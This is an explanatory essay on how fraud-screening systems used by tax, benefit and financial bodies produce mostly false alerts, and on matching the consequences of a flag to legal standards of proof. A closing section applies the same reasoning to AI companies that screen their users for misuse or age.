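# Overseeing AI systems built to catch wrongdoers among the people they score

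## What a screening system does and why ordinary oversight fits it badly

A screening system scores many people in order to find the few who are breaking a rule. Tax authorities use such systems on returns, benefit agencies on claims, banks on their customers' payments, and ride-hailing companies on their drivers. Some are machine-learning models trained on past cases, and others are lists of hand-written rules. Either way, the system turns data about a person into a score, and the agency or company that runs it (the operator) acts on that score. Most of the people scored have done nothing wrong, and often the same is true of most of the people flagged. This can happen even when the system is well built.

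### One claim, from data to consequence

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a model to score requests before the money goes out.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the model, describes most of what happens to a request for an advance. The model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of earlier advances, uses the claim data to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. A score above a set level, the threshold, raises an alert (or flag), which here means a referral to a DWP employee. The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The referral carries no risk rating,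 and DWP also refers a random control group of requests, chosen regardless of score, so the employee cannot tell whether the model picked the case. An honest claimant whom the model flags and the employee clears waits a median of one day longer than someone whose request was approved automatically. A declined claimant can ask again, and the refusal does not decide the underlying claim.

Other operators impose the consequence at a different stage. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran 76 filters in the 2025 filing season to catch people who file a return in somebody else's name. An alert generally stops the refund, and the check comes afterwards. The IRS tries to clear the return from its own data, and if it can't, it writes to the taxpayer asking for proof of identity. Michigan had no check at all. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law professor's study of fraud detection in welfare,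 recounts how the state's MiDAS system accused over 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years without any human involvement, and demanded repayment with 400 percent penalties. An audit later found 93 percent of the accusations wrong.

### Two numbers with one name

MiDAS was broken in several ways, but that 93 percent doesn't by itself show that a system is broken. Even when a system works as designed, a large majority of its alerts can be wrong.

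If 1 percent of a million people are cheating (the base rate), there are 10,000 cheats and 990,000 honest people. A system that catches 80 percent of the cheats and flags 5 percent of the honest people would produce 8,000 correct alerts and 49,500 false positives, so 86 percent of its alerts would be wrong.

The 5 percent is the *false positive rate*: the share of all innocent people whom the system flags. The 86 percent is the *false share of alerts*: the share of alerts that land on innocent people. The remaining 14 percent of alerts, the right ones, is the *hit rate*. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of cheats caught and *f* for the false positive rate,

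false share of alerts = (1 − *b*)*f* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A few variations show which of the three numbers does the work.

| Base rate | Cheats caught | False positive rate | Right alerts per million | Wrong alerts per million | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 86% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 10,000 | 49,500 | 83% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 55% |
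| 10% | 80% | 5% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 98% |

Catching every last cheat barely helps. Flagging fewer honest people helps a good deal, and so does looking for something common.

The numbers in the first row also appear in *P-values* (2016), a paper about misread statistics in science. The paper describes the mistake of seeing a 5 percent error rate and concluding that 5 percent of the reported findings are false. An official makes the same mistake if they hear "5 percent false positives" and conclude that the person on the screen is 95 percent certain to be a cheat.

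The two numbers often go by the same name. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that takes up taxpayers' cases, defines the "false positive rate" as legitimate returns selected divided by all returns selected, which is the share of alerts that are false. Its *IRS Fraud Detection* puts this rate at 81 percent for most of 2018 in the IRS programme for refund fraud other than identity theft. Under the textbook definition, that figure would mean the IRS had flagged four in five of the country's honest taxpayers. The IRS calls the same quantity the "false detection rate" in its replies in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *False Positive Rates*, and statisticians call it the false discovery rate.

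*The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives both numbers for the identity theft filters. In processing year 2024 the filters selected 2.4 million legitimate returns, which was 1.4 percent of all returns filed. The percentage of legitimate returns selected would be slightly higher, but fraud is so rare that the difference is small. Of all the returns selected that year, 52 percent were legitimate. The 1.4 percent approximates an honest filer's chance of having a refund frozen. An employee deciding what to do about a frozen return needs the 52 percent, because it estimates the chance that the return is legitimate.

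Even the 52 percent may make the system look better than it is. When the auditors counted, the IRS had confirmed only 185,000 of the 4.4 million returns selected in 2024 as identity theft. Another 2.4 million were legitimate, which leaves about 1.8 million unresolved. Many of those could have come from thieves who never answered the letter, and some from honest people who never managed to prove who they were. The Taxpayer Advocate Service had complained years earlier that the IRS lacked the research to tell the two apart.

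More data does not necessarily prevent false alerts, because a system with more indicators also gives innocent people more ways to match. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system with 1,000 indicators that flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a half-percent chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but any 15 will trigger an alert, and about 1 innocent person in 4,400 will match that many, or some 226 in a city of a million. The model is idealised (for example, it treats the indicators as independent), and how bad 226 false alerts are depends on the number of real targets. If the city holds ten terrorists and the system finds them all, 96 percent of the alerts are false. If it holds 10,000 benefit cheats and the system catches 80 percent of them, under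 3 percent are false.

### The case for screening

Fraud losses are large, though nobody knows them precisely. In its first government-wide estimate, *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, put direct losses to fraud at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, or 3 to 7 percent of federal obligations. GAO collected data on proven and suspected fraud from twelve agencies' inspectors general for 2018 to 2022, then simulated undetected fraud; 90 percent of the simulated results fell in that range. The White House budget office objected to the reliance on simulation. It set aside spending it considered low-risk, applied the top of the range to the rest, and got a fraud rate it found implausible. GAO answered that its percentages do not carry over to individual programmes. That is a fair reply, but it also means the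 estimate cannot justify any particular screening system.

The range leaves out tax fraud, which GAO's *Tax Fraud* (September 2026) separately estimates at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. The British figures are smaller, and they are more reliable because DWP checks a random sample of claims. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 3.2 percent of benefit spending, £9.9 billion, was overpaid, including 2.2 percent of spending lost to fraud. The fraud figure includes cases where the reviewer only suspected intent.

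Professional criminals commit some benefit fraud. Gilman, a severe critic of welfare screening, accepts estimates that criminals took $100 billion to $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, largely through organised identity theft.

The obvious alternative is to check everybody. DWP used to do this for Universal Credit advances, which it paid only after the claimant had attended a face-to-face appointment. In the example above, checking everyone would take a million checks, nearly all of them on honest people. Screening takes 57,500 checks but misses 2,000 of the 10,000 cheats. If the operator checked 57,500 people at random instead, it would find about 575 cheats, compared with 8,000 using the system. The ratio between the two hit rates, about 14 here, is the system's *lift*. DWP reports a lift of around 3 for its advances model.

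Mass checking also takes thousands of staff. DWP has a separate programme that reviews existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the programme had 3,100 of the department's own staff by April 2024 and about 2,600 contracted agents as well by January 2025, and that it has reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million. In 2024-25 the reviews found one claim in five incorrect and nothing wrong with the rest. A random sample had found 24 percent incorrect, but DWP says the two figures can't really be compared because the random exercise counts errors as small as 10p. The advances model is much smaller and has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022.

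Where a reliable record exists, an operator can look up the fact and doesn't need a score. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by GAO's chief scientist, cites the US Treasury's matching of payments against death records, which the Treasury credits with a net benefit of $109 million in its first year. Some screening fills in for a record that arrives late. Pension payers have until 31 March to report to the IRS what they paid, but the filing season opens in January. In the 2024 season, about 15 million of the 20 million returns reporting pension income came in before the IRS had the matching form. The IRS estimates that earlier deadlines for forms like this could protect $944 million over ten years.

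### Where the usual safeguards lose their grip

False alarms follow the same arithmetic in medicine, where a good test for a rare disease also flags mostly healthy people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this comparison to "high-risk" labels for violence. But a medical test serves the patient, while a screening system mostly serves its operator, against the interests of some of the people it scores. This difference has five consequences, each of which weakens a common safeguard for scoring tools.

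A doctor can treat a patient's doubts about a result as useful information, but a claimant who disputes a fraud flag is saying what a cheat would also say, which gives the operator a ready reason to discount the complaint. Gilman calls this attitude a "fraud-first presumption", and describes Michigan's computer-generated notices as designed to make people admit to fraud inadvertently. Complaints are therefore a weaker way of finding errors, though they still work if somebody who does not run the system counts them. In the first nine months of 2018 the Taxpayer Advocate Service received 63,637 cases about refunds held for wage checks, up from 16,432 a year before. It raised them with the IRS, which agreed to have one of the filters responsible look for matching documents daily instead of weekly.

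In fraud screening, the two kinds of error also harm different people. Missed fraud costs the operator money, while a false alarm harms the person flagged. In medical screening, both errors hurt the patient, who can weigh one against the other. In the 2026 filing season, the IRS suspended more than 14 million returns during processing, and over a million people whose refunds missed the normal processing time waited about five and a half weeks on average (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2026). The IRS has declined to set a target for the share of its alerts that are false, though it says it weighs the burden on taxpayers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that two of the filters select only returns claiming credits for low earners, for whom even a three-week delay could mean hardship.

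One change to the IRS's identity theft filters shows how stopping more fraud can also mean stopping many more honest returns. The IRS widened its criteria to meet a new pattern of fraud, and selections of the affected kind of return rose from 78,000 to 263,000. TIGTA found that the legitimate share of those selections rose from 22 to 50 percent, so the filters stopped roughly twice as many suspect returns and nearly eight times as many legitimate ones. The change may have been justified. The interests of the IRS and taxpayers also overlap most in identity theft cases, since a thief's return that slips through can leave the real taxpayer waiting about 18 months for the IRS to sort it out. Still, the operator's own interest in avoiding false alarms is a weaker safeguard here.

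The operator learns who was guilty only in the cases that somebody chose to check, a problem known as selective labels. A cheat whom the system missed keeps quiet, unlike a patient whose cancer a test missed, who gets ill and comes back. This makes the operator's own records less reliable for testing the system.

A hospital can publish how its test works, but an agency looking for wrongdoers may keep its system secret. DWP's record of the advances model withholds the architecture, the training data and the number of cases scored, citing the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. In the TIGTA audit, the feature of tax returns that drove selections up to 263,000 is blacked out. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.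 There is a real reason for some of this secrecy, since the National Audit Office accepts that openness can help fraudsters. But secrecy also weakens outside scrutiny and leaves the flagged person unable to point out which piece of data is wrong.

Operators keep the details of screening systems secret because cheats adapt. People who file false returns for a living change their returns when the old kind stops working, which is usually called gaming, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance in response to a new scanner. In the 2025 fiscal year the IRS received 312 alerts through the network it shares with state agencies and the tax industry, and acted on 94 of them, for instance by writing or adjusting a filter. Honest filers know nothing about the filters and go on filing as before, so a widened filter can start to catch people whose behaviour has not changed. A test before launch,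 the standard safeguard for a diagnostic tool, measures how well a screening system catches people using last year's methods.

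## Matching what a score may trigger to how strong it is as evidence

A fraud flag can have very different consequences. At DWP it sends a request to an employee, at the IRS it freezes a refund, and in Michigan it led straight to an accusation and a penalty. An alert that is right one time in seven may justify checking somebody's paperwork but not fining them. Courts faced this problem long before anybody scored benefit claims, and they developed several standards of proof.

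### How sure the law wants to be

A standard of proof sets how sure a decision-maker must be before acting against someone. To stop and search a person, police generally need reasonable suspicion, which requires specific grounds but can fall well short of probable guilt. Most civil cases are decided on the balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in America), meaning a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. American law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for weighty civil decisions such as committing someone to hospital against their will. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The choice of standard can decide a case. A jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victims' families later won a civil suit against him over the same killings.

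Some scholars read these standards as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the usual figures as more than 50 percent for the balance of probabilities, 75 to 80 for clear and convincing evidence, and about 95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Reasonable suspicion has no settled number. Courts mostly avoid numbers, and some refuse to define reasonable doubt, saying that jurors already know what it means. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) mentions a survey that asked judges to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a probability. Almost a third answered 100 percent, which no real evidence reaches, and over two thirds answered 95 percent or less.

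An operator can respond to a flag by asking the person a question, delaying a payment, suspending a payment or an account, imposing a penalty, or reporting the person to the police. These responses run roughly from mild to severe, but the harm depends on who is affected. A two-week delay can hurt somebody without savings more than a fine hurts a company. Suspension can also be harsher than it sounds, as when HMRC, the British tax authority, suspended payments before making any enquiry.

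### The probability that justifies a step

Suppose the probability that a flagged person is guilty is *p*. Let *H* be the harm of acting against an innocent person and *M* the harm of sparing a guilty one. If the operator acts, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it does nothing, the expected harm is *pM*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*).

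Legal probabilists derive the same rule for courts. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 90 percent.

Here is the rule with made-up costs, where sparing a guilty person always costs 20.

| Step | Harm to an innocent person (*H*) | Probability needed | Roughly comparable legal standard |
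|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a document | 1 | 5% | Reasonable suspicion at most |
| Delay a payment | 5 | 20% | Reasonable suspicion |
| Suspend a payment | 15 | 43% | Just under the balance of probabilities |
| Impose a penalty | 200 | 91% | Near beyond reasonable doubt |

The last figure also follows from the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, then *H* is ten times *M* and the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent.

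The maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person implies acting only when the probability of guilt is above about 91 percent. The actual ratio of guilty people spared to innocent people punished depends on how the probabilities are spread across the population. If 1,000 of 10,000 people have a 95 percent probability of guilt and the other 9,000 have 1 percent, an operator using this threshold punishes about 50 innocent people and spares about 90 guilty ones, which is less than two to one. If 1,000 of the low scorers had a 50 percent probability instead, the operator would still punish about 50 innocent people but would spare about 580 guilty ones.

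The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *M*, so high stakes alone do not call for more certainty. If an offence is ten times as serious and the penalty hurts ten times as much, the threshold stays the same. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) raises this among other objections to the usual defence of the criminal standard, pointing out that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too.

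The table also makes the harsher steps look better than they are, because it is based on the assumption that every step prevents the whole loss of 20. If that were true, the operator should always just ask for documents, since that harms innocent people least. A harsher step makes sense only if it prevents some loss that a milder one doesn't. Say asking for documents prevents 12 of the 20, because some cheats give up and others send forged papers, while a suspension prevents all of it. Suspending someone instead of asking for documents then adds 14 to the harm if they are innocent and prevents 8 more of the loss if they are guilty. The threshold for choosing suspension over asking for documents is therefore 14/(14 + 8), or 64 percent, instead of 43 percent.

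Checks also take staff time whether or not the person is guilty. If the value of that time is *C*, the threshold becomes (*H* + *C*)/(*H* + *M*). For a question that takes staff time valued at 1, the threshold would be about 10 percent instead of 5.

This only works if *p* is a real probability. A score is *calibrated* if, among all the people scored at 40 percent, about 40 in 100 turn out to be guilty. Many scores are far from calibrated. Developers often train fraud models on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases, because real fraud is rare and the model needs examples. If only 1 percent of the real population commits fraud, a 90 percent score from such a model corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent. An official who took the 90 percent at face value would think it nearly enough for a penalty, but given the costs above, it is barely enough for a question. Operators can correct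 for this only if they know the real base rate, which selective labels make hard to learn.

The average hit rate can also mislead. In the earlier example it is 14 percent, above the 5 percent needed for a question, but people who only just crossed the threshold will have a lower probability than the average, and some may be below 5 percent. Each step needs its own cut-off, set so that even the weakest case above it meets the probability that step requires.

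Nobody has good figures for *H* and *M*, so an operator could choose ones that justify whatever it already does. It is often more useful to start from what the operator does and work out how it must be weighing the two harms. About 7 percent of the accusations made by Michigan's MiDAS were right, so fining people based on them made sense only if sparing a cheat was at least 13 times as bad as wrongly fining an honest person with a 400 percent penalty, which is very hard to believe. The IRS's refund freezes are easier to justify. If every return it selected for identity theft in 2024 and didn't find legitimate was fraudulent, freezing refunds made sense as long as paying a thief was slightly worse than delaying an honest filer. If only the 185,000 confirmed cases were fraudulent, paying a thief would have to be about 23 times as bad. Even that might be true, since a false refund can be worth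 thousands of dollars and most honest filers are delayed by weeks, but it is much less clear for a filer who needs the refund to pay the rent.

### Deterring cheats without scaring off everyone else

The rule treats guilt as a settled fact about the person being scored, which is close enough for some decisions. Stopping a payment before it goes out prevents a loss, much as treating a disease early keeps it from getting worse. Kaplow also makes this comparison with medicine. Doctors decide on surgery by weighing what the operation does to sick patients against what it does to healthy ones, not by asking whether the patient is more than 50 percent likely to be ill. Kaplow thinks decisions about future conduct, such as licences, should work roughly this way.

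Penalties are different, because the money has usually gone and their main purpose is to affect what other people do. A cheat is deterred if the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Because the system sometimes makes mistakes, honest people also face an expected penalty, and some will decide that claiming isn't worth the risk. Kaplow calls this effect *chilling* and argues that the standard of proof should balance it against deterrence.

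Suppose an agency checks 1 claim in 20 and the penalty is £4,000. Under a strict standard, it penalises 80 percent of the cheats it checks and 10 percent of the honest people, so the expected penalty is £160 for a cheat and £20 for an honest claimant. If the agency accepts weaker evidence, it might penalise 90 percent of the cheats and 20 percent of the honest people, which raises the expected penalties to £180 and £40. The looser standard deters cheats who stood to gain between £160 and £180, but it also drives away honest people whose claims were worth between £20 and £40 to them after the trouble of claiming. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many people are in each group, so the probability that a particular claimant is guilty isn't enough to settle it.

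Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, gives the general condition. The best standard is the one where

*f*<sub>H</sub>(*b*<sub>H</sub>) · (*h* − *b*<sub>H</sub>) = *γ* · *p*′<sub>B</sub> · *f*<sub>B</sub>(*b*<sub>B</sub>) · *b*<sub>B</sub>.

The left side is the gain from deterring a few more harmful acts: the number of undecided would-be offenders times the net harm each would do (the harm *h* minus the offender's own benefit *b*<sub>H</sub>). The right side is the loss from discouraging a few more lawful acts. Here *γ* is how common opportunities for lawful conduct are compared with harmful ones, *p*′<sub>B</sub> is how fast wrongful penalties rise as rightful ones rise, and the rest is the number of undecided honest people times what each loses by staying away. In a benefits system *γ* is large because most claimants are honest, which favours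 demanding stronger evidence. Kaplow counts the offender's own benefit as a loss to society when the act doesn't happen, which looks odd for fraud. Leaving it out would favour accepting weaker evidence.

A stricter standard can also increase the number of innocent people whom the system penalises. Because each honest person is safer, more of them come forward, and the system can make more mistakes in total. Where the authorities start from a reported offence and look for the culprit, a stricter standard can also weaken deterrence, leading to more offences, more investigations and more chances to catch the wrong person. Kaplow says these effects are plausible in some settings, but not that they usually outweigh the protection a stricter standard gives each innocent person.

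He also objects to any model that treats the harm from each kind of mistake as a fixed number, because both depend on how people respond. This objection applies directly to *H*/(*H* + *M*), at least for penalties. His own rule requires quantities that agencies rarely have, such as the number of eligible people on the edge of not claiming. He admits that these would be difficult to find, but replies that setting a proper 50 percent standard would take almost the same information. This is less true of a screening system, since a calibrated score supplies the probability directly for as long as people behave as before. A reasonable compromise is to use *H*/(*H* + *M*) for holding back a payment, and to consider how many honest people would stop claiming when deciding on penalties.

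### Who pays for a false accusation

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Raman Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) belongs to a field that studies how people change their data to get past a scoring system. It examines what an operator does when it can choose both how much to check and how hard to punish. In the paper's running example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant who falls short can earn the credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake the asset figure at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender catches 5 percent of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 plus 5 percent of 2, or 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it catches 40 percent, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

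In this model, applicants care only about the chance of being caught multiplied by what they lose if caught. A 10 percent chance of losing 8 deters them as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 4. Checking costs the operator money but a bigger penalty doesn't, so an operator that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations picks the heaviest penalty it can and checks as little as possible. A planner who counts that harm checks more and sets a lighter penalty.

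In one simulation based on their formula, half of the applicants are honest, a check is 16 percent as likely to flag an honest applicant as a fake one, the strongest temptation to fake is worth 0.85, and the heaviest possible loss is 8. The operator sets the loss at 8 and catches 11 percent of fakes, while the planner sets it at about 4.8 and catches 18 percent. The planner accuses more honest people, about 2.9 percent compared with 1.7 percent, but each accusation does much less damage, so the total harm to honest people is roughly 40 percent lower.

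This depends on harm rising faster than the penalty, so that losing twice as much hurts more than twice as badly. That is a reasonable assumption for people with little money. If harm rose only in proportion to the penalty, the planner would choose the maximum penalty too. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also assume that people know how likely the operator is to catch them, which operators usually keep secret. The result concerns the choice between checking and punishing, not the amount of checking alone. In another simulation, where the penalty is fixed, the operator checks slightly more than is best for society because it ignores the honest people whom the extra checks catch.

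Kaplow's analysis gives some reason to prefer heavy penalties, because these let a court require strong evidence without losing deterrence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti don't include a standard of proof, so their model can't settle the disagreement. They do agree that checking and punishment can substitute for each other, and that once the temptation to cheat is gone, extra checks deter nobody and fall only on honest people.

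### When a high probability is not proof

Suppose an operator has a well-calibrated score of 95 percent and a penalty that requires 91 percent. Under the rule, the operator should impose it. Many scholars of evidence would object, even if the score were higher.

In the gatecrasher case, the organisers of a rodeo issue no tickets, and 501 of the 1,000 spectators get in without paying. The organisers sue one spectator, and those numbers are their only evidence. He is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, which should be enough in a civil court, but almost nobody thinks the organisers should win. The prison yard case poses the same problem for the criminal standard. Of 100 prisoners, 99 attack a guard and one takes no part, but nobody can say which one, so each is 99 percent likely to be guilty.

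*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares statistical evidence with a witness's testimony using the blue bus case, in which a bus injures somebody. In one version, a witness who is right 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company runs 70 percent of the buses in the area. The chance of a mistake is the same, yet courts would accept the testimony and typically reject the market share as evidence.

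Thomson's explanation is about causes. In her version of the case, a taxi causes an accident and Red Cab runs six out of ten taxis in town. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help to explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection with the accident. Thomson calls evidence that has this connection *individualized evidence*, and she says it can be statistical. For example, if an employer's workforce looks very different from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the plaintiff's rejection. She thinks the market share lacks something like a guarantee, because a court that relied on it and turned out to be right would just have been lucky. In her view, the worse the consequences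 of relying on a mistake, the surer somebody should be that they have a guarantee.

A model that scores benefit claims for fraud might use the fact that ten claims all pay into the same bank account, which an organised fraud would explain. It might also use the claimant's postcode, which a fraud by this claimant wouldn't explain at all. The model combines them into one number, so an official who sees "95 percent" can't tell whether it rests more on evidence like the shared account or evidence like the postcode.

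Enoch and his co-authors use a different test, which they call *sensitivity*: would the evidence still point at the accused person if they were innocent? If you believe your lottery ticket lost because the odds were a million to one, you would believe it even if you had won. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you would probably have believed something different had you won. Similarly, the witness's testimony would probably have been different if the accused were innocent, but the market share would have been the same.

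They then argue that courts shouldn't care about this for its own sake. If you were choosing a legal system for your children to live under, and one convicted only on evidence that amounts to knowledge while the other convicted fewer innocent people, they think you should obviously choose the second. They distrust bare statistics because of their effect on incentives, an argument they build on the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If the court will convict him because 98 percent of the crowd are gatecrashers, it will convict him even if he pays, so he might as well not pay. In Kaplow's terms, the penalty is equally likely for honest and dishonest people, so it deters nobody.

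Some of the inputs to a fraud score usually respond to what the person does. But to the extent that a penalty rests on somebody's age or neighbourhood, it gives them no reason to be honest. Philosophers still argue over the details. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their sensitivity test against Michael Pardo, who thinks a rival property, safety, is the one that matters legally. They also repeat their doubts about letting theories of knowledge decide legal policy.

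Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, deny that a profile is evidence of a particular crime at all. They imagine an area where prior offenders commit 80 percent of burglaries but make up 1 percent of the population. Learning that someone has a record then seems to make that person 80 times as likely to be the burglar. But they argue that the 80 percent describes burglaries in general, and this burglary may be unusual. In their example, prior offenders commit 95 percent of night-time burglaries in poor areas but only 40 percent of daytime ones in rich areas. They say nobody can put a number on the evidence without knowing which kind of burglary this is and the figure for that kind.

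The example doesn't fully support the conclusion. If prior offenders are 1 percent of the population, then 40 percent still makes the record strong evidence, with a ratio of 40 instead of 80. The figure would have to fall to about 1 percent before the record meant nothing, and it is hard to see why we should assume an unknown burglary is that unusual. The argument is more convincing on the difference between a precaution and an accusation. Somebody who becomes more alert in a high-crime street is responding to a general risk. Somebody who has just been robbed and grabs a bystander because of his ethnic background is blaming a person for a particular act. Sending a claim for a check is much more like the precaution, while issuing a penalty on the score alone is like the accusation.

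In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose another test for punitive uses, which asks whether a piece of evidence would still have any value as evidence in a similar world without the relevant injustice. A system that uses past crime data to decide where to send police fails because the data's value depends on that injustice, while a camera recording of an offence passes.

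Some scholars think the preference for witnesses over statistics is simply a bias, since memory research has repeatedly shown that witnesses are often wrong. If relying on statistics leads to fewer mistakes, refusing them means convicting more innocent people or letting more guilty ones go. Courts are also inconsistent about refusing them. Some American appeal courts have allowed convictions that rest only on a DNA match from a database search, even though such a match is statistical evidence about how rare a genetic profile is.

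In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013), Edward Cheng tries to explain the intuition within a probabilistic standard of proof by replacing the fixed 50 percent threshold with a comparison between the two sides' stories. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the gatecrasher statistics have no weight as evidence because the organisers could produce them whether or not John paid. Christian Dahlman objects that under plausible assumptions they do favour guilt. One reason is that a gatecrasher is more likely than a paying customer to be found in a crowd full of gatecrashers.

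David Kaye's reply may be the most useful one for an operator. He argues that when a party offers only statistics, the court should wonder why there is nothing else and lower its estimate of how likely that party's claim is. This doesn't help much with the prison yard, where there is no other evidence to find, but it fits screening systems very well. A benefit agency can open the file, ask for a payslip or phone the employer. If it presents only the score, it has chosen not to gather other evidence. So there are good grounds for letting a score start a check but not decide its outcome, and they don't depend on any theory of knowledge.

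### A British fraud marker

Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation whose members include banks, lenders and insurers, has written down the evidence required to record someone in its National Fraud Database. A member that finds fraud can add a record, usually called a marker, which other members can see when they check an applicant. An innocent person with a marker could have trouble with every member that checks.

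Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* require every filing to meet a standard of proof with "four pillars", including reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed or attempted fraud or financial crime, evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous", and conduct that fits one of the database's defined case types. Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* adds that members may use the database only to prevent fraud and financial crime and to comply with the law. As a lower step, Cifas has a separate Intelligence Service for sharing information, and it tells members to file to the main database instead if they have enough evidence.

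People who think a marker is wrong can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Its published decisions give some idea of what the standard means in practice. In *DRN 3570640*, Tesco Personal Finance had filed a marker because a customer received fraudulent money into his account. The ombudsman explained that a firm essentially needs enough information to make a formal report to the police, and reasonable grounds "rather than mere suspicion". The customer had no evidence for his explanation, and the ombudsman thought he was responsible.

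Another decision, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6166928* on a marker filed by HSBC, instead describes the standard as "reasonable suspicion" supported by clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. The two descriptions may be compatible, since suspicion backed by rigorous evidence is more than mere suspicion. But lawyers usually treat grounds to believe something as stronger than grounds to suspect it, so a firm could decide a borderline case differently depending on which wording it read.

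Some of these cases also rest on the kind of evidence Thomson would accept. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5951161*, a mortgage applicant submitted bank statements that somebody had altered to misrepresent his spending. An altered statement is a trace of the particular act, and the ombudsman found that the lender, MPowered, could fairly conclude it had met the standard. In *DRN 5804162*, about a false statement to the insurer esure, the ombudsman weighed the customer's alternative explanations and found the filing fair and proportionate. Neither firm had to prove the customer's guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

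Whether the standard is high enough depends on how much a marker harms an innocent person. If it is as harmful as the penalty in the table above, with *H* at 200 and *M* at 20, the firm should be about 91 percent sure, and "reasonable grounds to believe" sounds less certain than that. *M* could be larger than 20, though, because a marker warns many firms at once, and that would lower the threshold. The firm that files the marker also bears little of the harm if it is wrong, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti expect an operator in that position to be too harsh. The ombudsman corrects some of that, but only for people who find out about the marker and complain.

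### AI companies and their own users

Companies that run AI chatbots also screen people for attempts to misuse the system or for being under age. They can decline one request, restrict an account, ask for proof of age, close the account or go to the police, and the same arithmetic applies to each response.

Age is the easier case. If a company wrongly guesses that an adult is 15 and gives them a restricted version of the chatbot, the harm is small as long as the adult can quickly correct the mistake. With *H* at 1 and *M* at 20, the company could restrict an account on a 5 percent chance that the user is a child, and it would be acceptable to be wrong about most of the people it restricts. But a 5 percent chance is enough only if the mistake is easy to correct. For an adult who has no identity document, or has good reason not to give one to a chatbot company, *H* could be 5 or 15, and the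 company would need to be much surer that the user is a child.

Misuse is harder because missing somebody can do enormous harm. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is trying to do something seriously dangerous, and a system catches 90 percent of them while flagging 0.1 percent of everybody else. Out of a million users, it would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about 8 percent of its alerts would be right. With the values in the table, that is high enough to justify asking a user a question but not closing their account. If *H* for closing an account is 15 and *M* is 2,000, the threshold drops below 1 percent and the company could close every flagged account.

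The rule's weak point in this setting is that anybody can justify nearly anything by making *M* large enough. Comparing steps helps, because the company can do something short of closing the account, such as holding back the dangerous answer and having somebody read the conversation. Closing the account then has to be justified by the harm those steps wouldn't prevent. If that is 100 of the original 2,000, and closing the account adds 14 to the harm done to an innocent user, the threshold is 14/114, or about 12 percent, so an 8 percent alert doesn't justify closing it.

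To judge such a company, an outsider would need the hit rate for each response and the number of people who appealed and won. The number of accounts it closed can't replace these figures, because a large total could mean that the company is catching many dangerous people or shutting out many harmless ones.

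## Measuring how many flagged people are innocent

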